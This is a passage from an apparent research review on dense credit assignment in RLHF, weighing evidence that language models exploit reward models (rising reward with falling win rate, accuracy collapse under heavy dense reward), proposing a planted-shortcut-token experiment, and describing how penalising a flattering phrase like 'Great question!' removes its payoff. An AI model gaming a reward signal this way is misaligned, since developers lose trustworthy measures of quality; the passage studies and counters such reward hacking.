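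The evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues saw no more over-optimisation with ABC than with ordinary RLHF, but say they did not explore this fully. An AI judge preferred their ABC dialogue model to the ordinary one 69 percent of the time. In Koo and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, Shapley rewards raised the reward from 4.35 to 4.46 while the win rate fell from 57.6 to 53.8 percent, which is consistent with exploitation. On the dialogue data, the reward hardly changed and the win rate rose.

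Singh and colleagues offer a clearer warning, although their credit didn't come from a reward model. When they gave dense credit a large weight, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percent, even though the credit stayed almost exactly aligned with the reference. The models also drifted about 30 times as far from their starting point as models trained with a small weight. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimising the dense reward.

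A developer could test directly whether accurate credit speeds up exploitation by planting a shortcut in a reward model, such as a token that raises the score. The developer would train language models against it with the reward placed on the final token, spread evenly over all tokens, divided according to the attributions, or divided according to shuffled attributions, and count how often the planted token appears after every hundred updates. If the token's frequency rises fastest with the unshuffled attributions, accurate credit does speed up exploitation.

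To stop a model from learning a known shortcut, a developer has to change the total score, for example by subtracting the points attributed to "Great question!". The size of the attribution then matters. If the phrase really adds 1 point and the attribution is 0.6, the model still gains 0.4 points by using it. If the attribution is 1.5, the model loses 0.5 points each time it uses the phrase.
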